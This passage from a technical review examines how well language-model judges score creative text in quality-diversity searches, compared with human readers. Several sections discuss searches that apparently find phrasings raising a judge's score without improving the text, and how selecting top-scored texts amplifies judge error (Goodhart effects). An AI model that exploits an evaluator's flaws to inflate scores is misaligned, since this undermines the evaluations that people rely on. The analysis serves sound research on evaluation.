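Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels independently, each using every label as often as before. The study reports no kappa, but the way the researchers picked the texts makes it possible to estimate one. Two of the five texts in a set normally came from one end of the axis, one from the middle and two from the other end, so the judge's labels were split roughly 40%, 20% and 40%. If people chose "neutral" for a share n of the texts, then

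pₑ = 0.4(1 − n) + 0.2n = 0.4 − 0.2n

With n = 0.2, pₑ is 0.36 and kappa is (0.73 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.58. Any n between 0 and 0.4 gives a kappa between 0.55 and 0.60. For the two annotators, kappa is also about 0.58 if each used the three labels 40%, 20% and 40% of the time, and somewhat lower if they used one of the end labels much more than the other.

A kappa of 0.58 means that agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect. The estimate assumes that few cells were empty, since a replacement from a nearby cell could change the judge's proportions. With 140 texts, the 73% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which puts kappa between about 0.47 and 0.69. That margin assumes the texts were independent, but many came from the same run and resembled one another.

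The two neutral cells make up a tenth of an archive but supplied about a fifth of the sample. The judge performed worst on neutral texts, so agreement over a whole archive might differ from agreement in the sample.

### Human QD scores

The human QD score rewards a set for good texts under all three labels. For each annotator, the calculation averages the ratings of the texts under each label and adds up the averages. Dividing by 15, the highest possible total, puts the result on a scale that ends at 1:

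H = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃) / 15

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the three average ratings, and a label the annotator never used counts as zero. The published score is the mean of the two annotators' results.

| Method | Opinions | Story genre | Story ending | Mean human QD score | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.500 | 0.696 | 3.50 |
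| Random search | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.533 | 0.606 | 3.30 |
| Quality-only search | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| MAP-Elites search | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.772 | 3.90 |

MAP-Elites search has the highest mean, but it leads the fixed prompt by only 0.005, and people rated the fixed prompt's texts higher. The search was 0.383 behind on opinions, 0.117 ahead on genre and 0.283 ahead on endings, so the differences nearly cancel in the mean. If the three tasks are treated as a sample, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2, which is 40 times the difference itself.

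The ratings are uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the average ratings of individual texts have a standard deviation of one point. The mean of five texts then has a standard error of about 0.45, and the mean over three tasks about 0.26. The difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.37, so the fixed prompt's lead of 0.23 could easily be chance. Neither calculation accounts for variation between runs, because every set came from a single run.

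The two prompt baselines differ only in whether the order of the three examples changes, so comparing them gives another idea of the noise. The shuffled prompt scored 0.272 lower than the fixed one on opinions, 0.211 higher on genre and 0.150 lower on endings. Bradley and colleagues interpret its lower average as a sign that fixed prompts are fragile, since language models are known to be sensitive to the order of examples. They may be right, but the genre result doesn't fit that pattern, and with only five texts per set, differences of this size could arise without any real effect.

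The human QD score also changes sharply when an annotator uses one more or one fewer label. If every text has a rating of 4, a set with all three labels scores 0.800 and a set with two scores 0.533. One person's decision to call a single story neutral can therefore change the score by far more than the difference between the top two methods.

### Where people and the judge differed

The judge and people disagreed most clearly on opinions. By the judge's scores, MAP-Elites search was significantly better than every baseline, but its human QD score was fourth out of five. The human score was low because people rated the texts 3.2 on average, compared with a perfect 5.0 for the fixed prompt. The sentiment labels didn't lower it, since both annotators and the judge agreed on them for all five texts.

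The question given to the judge probably explains part of this, since for opinions it covered only the topic. People also considered flow and repetition, and the search's opinions often repeated themselves. For stories, the question also covered flow and repetition, and the search did better with people. Five texts per task are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if the search produces texts with the qualities named in the question.

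The fixed prompt's perfect score also needs some caution, because the human QD score has no penalty for copying. Texts generated with the fixed and shuffled prompts sometimes contained whole passages from the researchers' examples, and an annotator could rightly give a 5 to a copy of a researcher's well-written opinion.

The search's best result, a human QD score of 0.933 for story endings, has a different weakness, in that the two annotators agreed on the labels of only two of the five stories. The score is the average of 0.867 from one annotator and 1.000 from the other. Both rated the stories highly, and each must have found a happy, a tragic and a neutral ending, because a set with only two labels can't score above 0.667.

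The judge's scores and human ratings also diverged when the researchers replaced the 13-billion-parameter writer with larger ones on the genre task. QD scores did not rise with size. The largest writer, with 70 billion parameters, levelled off at the lowest QD score of the three, but people gave its stories the highest average rating, 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the middle writer and 3.43 for the smallest.

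### The highest scores

Bradley and colleagues grouped the texts by judged quality, with similar numbers in each group, and found that the average human rating generally rose with judged quality up to 0.995. Between 0.995 and 1, human ratings no longer rose with judged quality. They suspected that the search had found phrasings that raised the judge's score without making the texts better.

Late in a search, many of the texts being compared score in this range. A text that scores 0.998 still replaces one that scores 0.996, but the human ratings give no reason to expect the new text to be better.

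Explanations other than judge exploitation are possible. Any correlation gets weaker within a narrow range of scores, because small differences in score are mostly noise. The analysis also pooled tasks with different quality questions and included unsuccessful variants of the search. For example, three of the six sets from judge-guided searches that started without the hand-written examples had average human ratings below 2, and texts from a few such sets could have lowered the average rating of the top-scoring texts. The researchers don't report results separately by task or method, so the study shows where the score stopped being useful but not why.

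### A comparison with embeddings

On opinions, the judge still worked better than a cruder measure, an embedding model that scored each text by how close its meaning was to short reference phrases. When Bradley and colleagues replaced the judge with this model in the standard version of the search, the human QD score fell from 0.617 to 0.308 and the average rating from 3.2 to 1.7. The judge also did better in the three other versions they tested. With embeddings, the top-scoring texts came to resemble the reference phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", much like the *Die Hard* text that contained no actual review. Each of these sets again had only five texts.

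### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended judge-guided search to other kinds of output. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) presents the approach as a way to automate interactive evolution, in which people score candidates for creative tasks by hand. It aims to move from "computable metrics" to qualities that someone can describe in words. In interactive evolution, the person who steers the search also checks the results. When a language model does the scoring instead, researchers have to add that check separately, and recent projects have done so in different ways.

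*StorySpark* (2026) evolves story premises in parts, such as the background, a character, the ending or a twist. During the search, judges score premises individually, because this takes little enough compute to do many times. For the finished premises, the system adds comparisons between pairs, tests of how useful a premise is in later steps, and measures of diversity, because the paper considers a single score a poor way to validate creative work. Changing the form of the evaluation makes it harder for a premise to succeed through a quirk of one scoring prompt. Human readers are still needed, since several forms of automatic evaluation can favor the same kinds of premise.

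*Recipes for Creativity* (2026) uses a real recipe competition as its point of reference. During the search, a judge scores each recipe and its accompanying story on a rubric in the style of the competition, and the scores determine which recipes appear in later prompts. The search also keeps several separate populations so that different lines of recipes can survive. The researchers compare the finished recipes in a separate evaluation. When they tested this evaluation on human entries, it did not reproduce the official result, although the winning recipe still scored well. They conclude that a model's evaluation is only a proxy for human judgement. The gap is understandable for food, since the competition's judges could taste the entries.

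Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, used GPT-4 to judge only the quality of creative writing, which it rated for coherence, fluency and relevance. The diversity axes combined an embedding of each text's meaning with formulas for sentiment, formality and readability. In 2023, one judge had scored both quality and diversity. With the two separated, a mistake that makes GPT-4 overrate a text won't also put that text in the wrong cell. But the formulas are the kind of crude measure that judges were meant to replace.

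Guo and colleagues compared their system with their own runs of the 2023 method, using 30 runs of 500 evaluations each. On writing, their system had a QD score of 63.3 against 44.8 and covered 52% of the archive against 37%. Dividing each QD score by its coverage gives a number proportional to the average judged quality of the elites. This number is about 122 for the new system and 121 for the older one, so nearly all the gain came from filling more cells. For ordinary sampling from the writing model it is 140, which means higher judged quality on average, but sampling filled only 26% of the archive.

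The GPT-4 judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with 300 human annotations, and the annotators' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.76. Those are good figures, but they do not show how well GPT-4 ranked the highest-scoring texts, where the 2023 judge failed. The human check also covered quality but not variety. The comparison would also favour the new system if it sorted every method's texts by that system's axes, because the 2023 method normally searches along axes that a judge defines.

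### QD-Rec

The 2026 recommendation system QD-Rec used much newer models. Ishida and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 write the recommendations and a GPT-5.6 model judge them. They chose a judge from a different model family to prevent self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model. The evaluation is still circular because the scores that guided the search also produced the reported quality. But the scores affect the archive less directly than in MAP-Elites. They help determine which item to consider next, while a separate novelty check and blind comparisons determine what enters the archive.

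Each run made 1,000 recommendations, and the researchers repeated each set-up five times. They compared the full method with two simpler versions. One chose items at random, and the other also wrote each explanation without seeing earlier ones. With Sonnet 5 as the writer, the full method usually had the highest quality on the judge's 10-point scale:

| Task | No examples, random items | Examples, random items | Full method |
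|---|---|---|---|
| Companies for Disney to buy | 2.40 | 2.51 | 2.91 |
| Companies for JPMorgan to buy | 2.88 | 2.54 | 3.04 |
| Papers for a researcher in open-ended search | 4.96 | 5.26 | 5.32 |
| Papers for a start-up researcher | 6.21 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| Customers for a 3D printer | 6.81 | 6.73 | 7.05 |
| Customers for an online course | 6.47 | 6.70 | 6.89 |

In a fourth task, the system recommended children's books that a particular reader had already rated on Goodreads, and that reader's star rating replaced the judge's quality score. The full method had no clear advantage on this task. With Sonnet 5, all three versions averaged between 4.12 and 4.19 stars out of 5.

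This result provides little evidence about whether the judge was right on the other tasks. The star ratings are for the books, so a better explanation can't raise them. One of the two readers had rated 1,117 books, and each run considered about 1,000 of them without repeats, so all three versions looked at nearly the same books for that reader. People had rated the books, but nobody rated the text that the system wrote.

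The archive kept growing throughout the run, but its semantic diversity changed little after about the first 100 recommendations. Ishida and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of entries. They suggest that the judge kept accepting new reasons whose meanings fell within the range the archive already covered.

A flat average doesn't prove that the later entries were redundant. The average difference between books drawn at random from a large library stays about the same however many are drawn, even though every book is new. The embeddings also covered the item's description, not just the explanation, and none of the full method's final archives contained the same item twice. Two recommendations could therefore look different because they concerned different companies, even if they gave the same reason for buying. To find out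 whether the archive kept gaining new reasons, people would have to read and label the explanations without seeing the judge's decisions.

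## How far judges agree with people about writing in general

The human checks on judge-guided searches are small, and those searches had already favoured texts that their judges scored highly. Larger studies compare judges with human readers on stories, essays and poems that did not come from such a search. The results differ sharply between classifying texts, which a search uses to measure diversity, and judging their quality. Language models recognise fixed poetic forms such as the sonnet well, but many do little better than chance at choosing the better of two pieces of creative writing.

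### Measuring agreement

Suppose a reader and a judge rate five stories from 1 to 10, and both count a rating of 6 or more as "good".

| Story | Reader | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 8 |
| E | 3 | 6 |

The reader calls four of the five stories good and the judge calls all five good, so their raw agreement is 80%. At those rates, chance alone would also produce 80% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0.

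Rank correlation ignores the cut-off and compares the order in which the reader and the judge put the stories. Five stories form ten pairs. The reader and the judge order eight pairs the same way and reverse two (A with B, and C with D). Kendall's rank correlation is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's rank correlation, another common measure, can give a different value for the same ratings, so a Kendall figure from one study can't be compared directly with a Spearman figure from another.

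This judge would be fairly useful for deciding which of two stories is better, but not for identifying which stories are good. MAP-Elites uses quality scores to make that kind of comparison between a new text and a cell's elite. Descriptors have to be right for each text by itself, so raw agreement and kappa are better measures for evaluating them.

In many tests of quality, the judge sees pairs of texts, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the text people preferred. In the example, accuracy is 80%. When there are no ties, Kendall's correlation is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing, which has an accuracy of 50%, gives a correlation of 0.

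### Choosing the better of two texts

Three large tests from 2025 use such pairs. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts and treats the story with more votes as the better one. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators scored pieces by 20 language models in eight broad genres, including fiction, poetry and scripts. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five datasets, four with expert preferences and one with crowd preferences.

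| Test | Pairs | Accuracy of prompted judges | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 2,480, all by people | 58% to 73% | 78% |
| Ying and colleagues, English part | 1,200, all by models | 46% to 69% | 82% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 4,729, by people and models | 41% to 64% | 74% |

The last column shows results for reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. They did better than every prompted judge in all three tests, so the human preferences contain patterns that a model can learn but prompted judges often miss. The prompted judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

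Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with Reddit votes on 73% of story pairs, the highest figure for a prompted judge. To make the votes a fairer measure of quality, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the winning story to be the newer one, so it couldn't win just by having had more time to collect votes. But they tested several wordings of the judge's prompt and used the most accurate, and some of those wordings asked the judge to predict Reddit votes. A judge asked about "high-quality" stories in a prompt that hasn't been tested this way might do worse.

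That figure also applies only to stories by people, whereas an archive mostly contains stories by models. In a follow-up, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their own reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom story 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting the workers' choices. With about 40 pairs, the margin of error is around 15 percentage points, so the test can't rule out that Claude predicts them modestly better than chance.

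Ying and colleagues used only model-written texts. Their 14 judges averaged 53.9% across English and Chinese. On 1,200 pairs, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. In English, nine judges scored above that range, led by Doubao-1.5-Pro at 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.7%. Four were within it, and one was slightly below. Ying and colleagues describe the overall average as indistinguishable from chance, but that is true of only some of the judges.

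Accuracy also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the preferred English poem in 80% of pairs but the preferred English script in only 35%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts, so both figures are rough. Still, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, though a few unusual scripts could explain this because all the judges saw the same pairs. If the differences between genres are real, a judge in an archive sorted by genre will choose elites well in some cells and badly in others.

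Chakrabarty and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse than guessing, averaging 40.9% over the five datasets. Most of the shortfall comes from a dataset that pairs human writing with AI writing, where GPT-4o picked the experts' choice only 7.5% of the time. It averaged 49% on the other four. OpenAI's later o3 model scored 67.7% on the same human-and-AI pairs and 64.3% overall, so one model's results are weak evidence of how the next will perform.

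The human-and-AI pairs are also an odd test of quality. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing and doesn't assess quality, got every pair right, so the experts in effect always chose the human text. The best reward model got 99.8% right, possibly in part by recognising AI writing. Its accuracy was 67.3% on pairs in which both texts were by people, one an award-winning author and the other a student on a writing programme. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did just as well on those pairs without special training.

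### Ratings of single stories

MAP-Elites judges usually score one text at a time, which is harder to do consistently than comparing two. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of scoring on 100 stories by people and 100 by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same qualities without being told who had written each story.

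On the human stories, Kendall's correlation between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration (how detailed and developed a story is), 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Without ties, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers put about 62% of pairs of stories in the same order. But there were many ties, because the judge gave most of the human stories the top rating for creativity. The judge's average creativity rating was 4.90, compared with 3.16 from the readers.

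The judge gave all 100 AI stories a perfect 5 for creativity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality and value. A search that used any of these as its quality score would have rated every AI story equally, so each cell would have kept its first story or replaced it by a random tie-break.

These correlations are far below the 0.84 that Guo and colleagues reported for their GPT-4 judge. Besides the different judge, a likely reason is that GPT-4 rated coherence, fluency and relevance, which are easier to recognise than surprise. A high correlation is also easier to get when the sample includes some incoherent texts than when all the stories are competent.

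One weakness of the study is that some readers may have rated a machine translation of the human-written stories instead of the author's own prose. Readers could choose English or Italian, and about 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated these stories into Italian.

### The limit set by disagreement between readers

Even a perfect judge can't agree with every reader if the readers disagree. Suppose a share q of readers prefers one of two texts. The chance that two randomly chosen readers agree is

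A = q² + (1 − q)²

A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a randomly chosen reader with probability q, the share of readers in the majority. If 70% of readers prefer one of two texts, two randomly chosen readers agree 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time, and the best possible judge agrees with a single reader 70% of the time. If the size of the majority varies between pairs of texts and the average agreement between two readers, A, is 58%, the best possible judge agrees with a single reader at most 70% of the time on average.

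*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compares a GPT-5.5 judge with experts on ten pairs of AI-generated research reports. Two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge agreed with a single expert 68% of the time, close to the 70% limit set by disagreement among the experts. It also matched the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%, and agreement about research reports may not carry over to stories.

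The example also shows why a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better taste. The judge only has to be close to the majority view, while readers' individual tastes lower their agreement with each other.

An accuracy of 73% could therefore be excellent or mediocre, depending on how often readers agree with each other. Fein and colleagues don't report this for their stories, though they cite psychological research in which expert writers largely agreed when ranking poetry and prose. Ying and colleagues measured agreement while training their annotators but don't publish the result. However, they kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, so the annotators matched the final label at least 67% of the time. The average judge was well below that, although the comparison favours the annotators because their own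 votes decided the label.

Ratings have a similar limit, because an average of a few readers is noisy. Tutone and colleagues collected about 2.2 ratings per story. Suppose the ratings of any two readers have an ordinary correlation of r = 0.3. The highest correlation that a perfect judge could have with the average of two readers is then

√(2r / (1 + r)) = √(0.6 / 1.3) ≈ 0.68

If the ratings follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.48, so the judge's 0.23 for creativity is about half of what was possible. This kind of noise is a poor explanation for the judge's correlation of 0.01 for surprise, unless readers hardly agreed on which stories were surprising.

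### Texts that divide readers

A judge's single score is especially hard to interpret when readers want different things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the human averages with scores from four prompted judges, six reward models and 56 other language models.

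The models' scores followed the human averages less closely when responses were of similar quality or when the 25 people disagreed strongly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the parts of the paper about how alike different models' responses are, but their criticism doesn't cover the comparison with human ratings.

Part of the drop for responses of similar quality is a statistical effect. If a judge's errors and the true quality of the texts both have a standard deviation of one point, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.71. If the texts' quality varies only half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the judge's errors are no larger. The drop therefore doesn't show that judges make bigger mistakes on such texts.

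MAP-Elites compares texts of the same kind, and once the weak elites are gone, those texts are often of similar quality too. An accuracy figure from a benchmark with clear winners is then too optimistic. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their own reward model's scores with nine professional writers' rankings of drafts and edited versions. When two texts differed by no more than half a point on the model's ten-point scale, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when they differed by more than three points. Some of these texts were chosen for their high scores, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary drafts.

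Readers also disagree with each other, and a more accurate judge wouldn't solve that problem. If half of readers rate a story 5 and half rate it 2, it averages 3.5 and is replaced in its cell by a story that everyone rates 4, even though half the readers prefer the first story. An archive with one elite per cell preserves differences in genre and tone, but not differences in taste within a cell.

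### Experts and ordinary readers

A judge's agreement with people also depends on whose preferences it is tested against. The best reward model from Chakrabarty and colleagues learned from edits that expert writers had made to AI paragraphs. It scored 72.6% on new paragraphs from the same project but only 51.0% on preferences from the crowd. The crowd saw different texts, so the difference in raters may not fully explain the gap. Still, a model that has learned professional taste evidently can't be assumed to predict what a wider public will choose.

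Prompted judges, by contrast, agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. On the expert-edited paragraphs, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all agreed with the experts between 37% and 42% of the time, so they usually sided against them. They agreed with the crowd's preferences between 55% and 60% of the time.

In the study by Tutone and colleagues, readers ranging from professors to people with no academic connection rated AI stories about as highly as human ones. The ratings differed significantly on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. The experts, by contrast, preferred human writing almost every time. The human texts also differed between the studies, since Tutone and colleagues used amateur stories from Reddit.

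Crowd workers and experts already judged machine-written text differently before modern chatbots. In *Deep-speare*, Lau, Cohn and colleagues (2018) built a system that wrote sonnets and tested them on crowd workers and an expert. The crowd workers largely could not tell the poems from human ones, but the expert found them weaker in readability and emotion. A high crowd rating can therefore mean only that a poem looks convincing at a glance, which may be enough for some uses of an archive.

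### Length, ornate prose and AI writing

Judges can learn a bias towards longer text from people. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, the longer story had more votes in 65% of pairs. A reward model they trained on unbalanced data strongly preferred longer stories. They removed this shortcut by keeping equal numbers of pairs won by the longer and the shorter story.

Ying and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. A few very long texts account for some of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. A judge that always picked the longer text might have done better than several of the judges they tested.

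Detail can have a similar effect. Tutone and colleagues checked which qualities went with high creativity ratings. In the judge's ratings, elaboration had the strongest link to creativity. The readers' creativity ratings were more closely linked to novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's creativity ratings were not linked to its own surprise ratings.

The evidence on ornate style is less direct. AI prose often contains clichés, overwritten descriptions and unnecessary explanation, and the experts who edited the AI paragraphs for Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to remove these faults. The prompted judges' low accuracy on those paragraphs suggests that the judges often prefer writing with these faults, but the experts made other changes too.

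The researchers also give an example in which a language model chose its own paragraph over one by the Nobel Prize-winning writer Annie Ernaux. Both paragraphs describe a restaurant meal at which a daughter notices her family's social class. Ernaux reports the scene plainly, while the model's version states that this was the moment when class became visible. The reasons the model gave were that its own paragraph had emotional depth and that Ernaux's descriptions were too literal.

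Researchers often call such choices self-preference, but that term covers both a judge favouring text from its own model and a judge favouring AI writing in general. The AI stories that the Llama judge rated as perfect came from five models by other companies. Choosing a judge from a different model family, as Ishida and colleagues did for QD-Rec, may therefore not prevent a general preference for AI writing.

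The same preference appears in academic prose. *LitReview Arena* (2026) ranks literature reviews by people and models using Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. Experts ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen judge gave the human drafts a rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, a gap so large that the higher-rated side should win almost every time. The judge agreed more closely with the experts on whether a review covered the right papers, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between their scores.

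A judge's general preference for AI writing doesn't change which candidate wins in an archive that contains only AI text, because every candidate gets the same advantage. The preference matters more when human and AI texts compete, for example if a search starts from human-written stories and the first generated versions replace them.

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge prefers the most machine-like text when all the texts are AI-written. Tutone and colleagues found that, across human and AI stories combined, their judge gave higher originality ratings to stories that were more predictable to a language model. Among the AI stories alone, the link was very weak and went in the opposite direction.

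### Form, genre, tone and sentiment

Labels are easier to test than quality when a text has features that anyone can check. Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, asked language models to identify the form of more than 4,100 poems that experts had labelled. The models recognised sonnets and other fixed forms with high accuracy, including uncommon ones such as sestinas and pantoums. They struggled with forms that have no fixed structure, such as those based on a poem's topic or visual features (reviewed in *Poller*, 2026).

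This may help explain why GPT-4 filed poems with limerick verses as hymns in Bradley and colleagues' poetry archive. A limerick has a fixed structure, while a hymn is defined mainly by its subject and purpose. The archive's three-line "sonnet" fits the pattern less well, but GPT-4 had to pick a label there even when none applied, whereas each expert-labelled poem had a correct answer.

Counting lines is enough to check some of these cases. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) did this for poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, expecting 14 lines for a sonnet, 19 for a villanelle and 39 for a sestina. The poems were often the right length, but across many forms they also tended to rhyme and use four-line verses. This can make forms hard to tell apart, because rhyming four-line verses are typical of both ballads and hymns.

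Other axes depend partly or wholly on readers' impressions:

| Axis | What decides the label | Where it gets difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | Counting | Prose poems |
| Rhyme scheme | The sounds at the ends of lines | Near-rhymes and regional accents |
| Narrator | Pronouns outside the dialogue | A first-person frame around a third-person story |
| Ending | Readers' impressions of the outcome | Characters whose interests conflict |
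| Genre of fiction | Readers' impressions and convention | Stories that mix genres |
| Tone | Readers' impressions | Irony |
| Sentiment | Readers' impressions of an attitude | A narrator who disagrees with the author |

The poetry tests don't show how well judges label tone or the genre of fiction. The benchmark by Ying and colleagues includes fantasy, mystery, romance and historical stories, but each text's genre comes from the request that produced it, and the judges only had to choose the better text. For horror and romance, the best evidence is still Bradley and colleagues' small study, in which the judge matched a person's label on 73% of texts across opinions and stories.

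Language-model judges have a stronger record of labelling sentiment in reviews than in fiction. The judge in that study was very accurate on sentences from film reviews, where the writer usually states an opinion about one film. In a story, a narrator can cheerfully describe committing a murder, so that the wording is positive but the events are terrible, and the author may intend it as a joke. A judge and a reader can understand such a story equally well and still label it differently, because the question doesn't specify whose attitude counts.

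On such axes, a wrong label can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable difference of opinion. If readers split evenly over whether a poem is dark or reflective, a judge that always labels it dark will place it in the same cell every time, but half of the readers will disagree with that placement.

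## What selecting the top-scored text does to judge error

Most tests of judges use texts that were not selected by score. An archive keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell, and a text can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrated it. Suppose a judge scores 100 equally good stories and makes small random mistakes. The top-scoring story is ahead only because the judge overrated it. For the same reason, a judge can be right on average about ordinary texts and still overrate nearly every text in the archive.

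### How much of an elite's score is error

A text's score is S = Q + E, where Q is the text's true quality, say the average rating from a large group of careful readers, and E is the judge's error. We center both at 0 and choose units so that Q has a standard deviation of 1 and E has a standard deviation of σ. We assume for now that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, and that the elite is the highest-scoring of n separately written texts.

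1. The scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²).
2. The highest of n draws from a standard bell curve has an expected value aₙ, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The elite's expected score is therefore aₙ√(1 + σ²).
3. Quality accounts for a share 1 / (1 + σ²) of the variance in scores. On average, it also accounts for that share of any one score's distance from the mean, and error accounts for the rest.

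Multiplying the elite's expected score by each share gives

expected true quality = aₙ / √(1 + σ²)

expected overstatement = aₙσ² / √(1 + σ²)

The one-axis searches in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* spread 2,000 iterations over 20 cells, or 100 texts per cell if every cell gets the same number. For n = 100, the formulas give:

| Standard deviation of error | Elite's score | Elite's true quality | Overstatement | Correlation of score and quality, all texts | Same correlation, elites only |
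|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

When the judge's error varies as much as quality, half of the elite's apparent gain is error. Halving the error's standard deviation removes about two thirds of the overstatement. Even the worst judge in the table picks texts that are better than average. But the elite's score rises as the judge gets worse, so a higher QD score from a different judge may only reflect larger errors.

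The last column shows why agreement on ordinary text overstates agreement on elites. Some loss of correlation among the top scores, like the one Bradley and colleagues found above 0.995, would occur even if the judge had no particular flaw to exploit.

Under these assumptions, the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals the correlation between score and quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides a rough test. A judge picked the best of four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

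Most of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts, because some prompts get better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, which is much closer to the 21% result. Ties probably explain part of the remaining gap, since the judge gave equal scores in 67% of pairs. An archive has the same problem if some of its cells are easier to write for. Scoring good romances above weak horror stories raises a judge's overall correlation, but those texts don't compete for the same cell, so the comparison never affects which one becomes an elite.

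### Rare but very large errors

Errors that follow a bell curve are seldom extreme. But a judge may also have a flaw that rarely affects the score but raises it a lot when it does, such as overrating texts that contain a certain phrase. Flaws like this can make the errors heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of very strong selection depends on the tail of the error. The proofs assume that error and quality are independent, and consider the texts that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the selected texts falls back to that of ordinary texts, because an extremely high score is then more likely to come from one enormous error. If the error's tail is thin enough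 and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises without limit, because an extremely high score then usually needs both a good text and a favourable error.

This can matter at the scale of a text archive. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a judge scores 99% of texts perfectly and adds 10 standard deviations to the scores of the other 1%, regardless of their quality.

| Texts per cell | Elite's true quality with this judge | With a perfect judge |
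|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | about 1.5 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 texts to 100 makes the elite worse, because the cell has probably received an overrated text by then. With 1,000 texts, about ten are overrated, and the cell keeps the best of those.

On ordinary texts, this judge's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The judge with equal variances in the earlier table has the same correlation, and its elites averaged 1.77. This judge's *rank* correlation is about 0.98, which would look excellent in a validation study. Guo and colleagues used 300 annotations to check their GPT-4 judge, and a sample of 300 texts would contain only about three that reveal the flaw.

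Limiting the score to a range doesn't necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case in the kind of training they study, where the size of the reward matters. MAP-Elites uses only the order of the scores, and converting a judge's log-odds into a probability between 0 and 1 preserves that order, so the overrated text still wins unless rounding produces a tie.

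It is an open question how heavy-tailed the errors of fiction judges are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one of which gave roughly bell-shaped scores to 16,000 samples of chatbot text. Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors, but neither model was a prompted judge reading stories. Kwa and colleagues also say that their more reassuring results require errors to be independent of quality, which real errors probably are not.

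### Cells for rare kinds of text

Selection affects descriptors too, because a cell collects whatever the judge assigns to it. Suppose 1% of the poems a model writes are limericks. The judge recognises 90% of them and wrongly labels 3% of all other poems as limericks. Out of 10,000 poems:

- 100 are limericks, and the judge labels 90 of them correctly.
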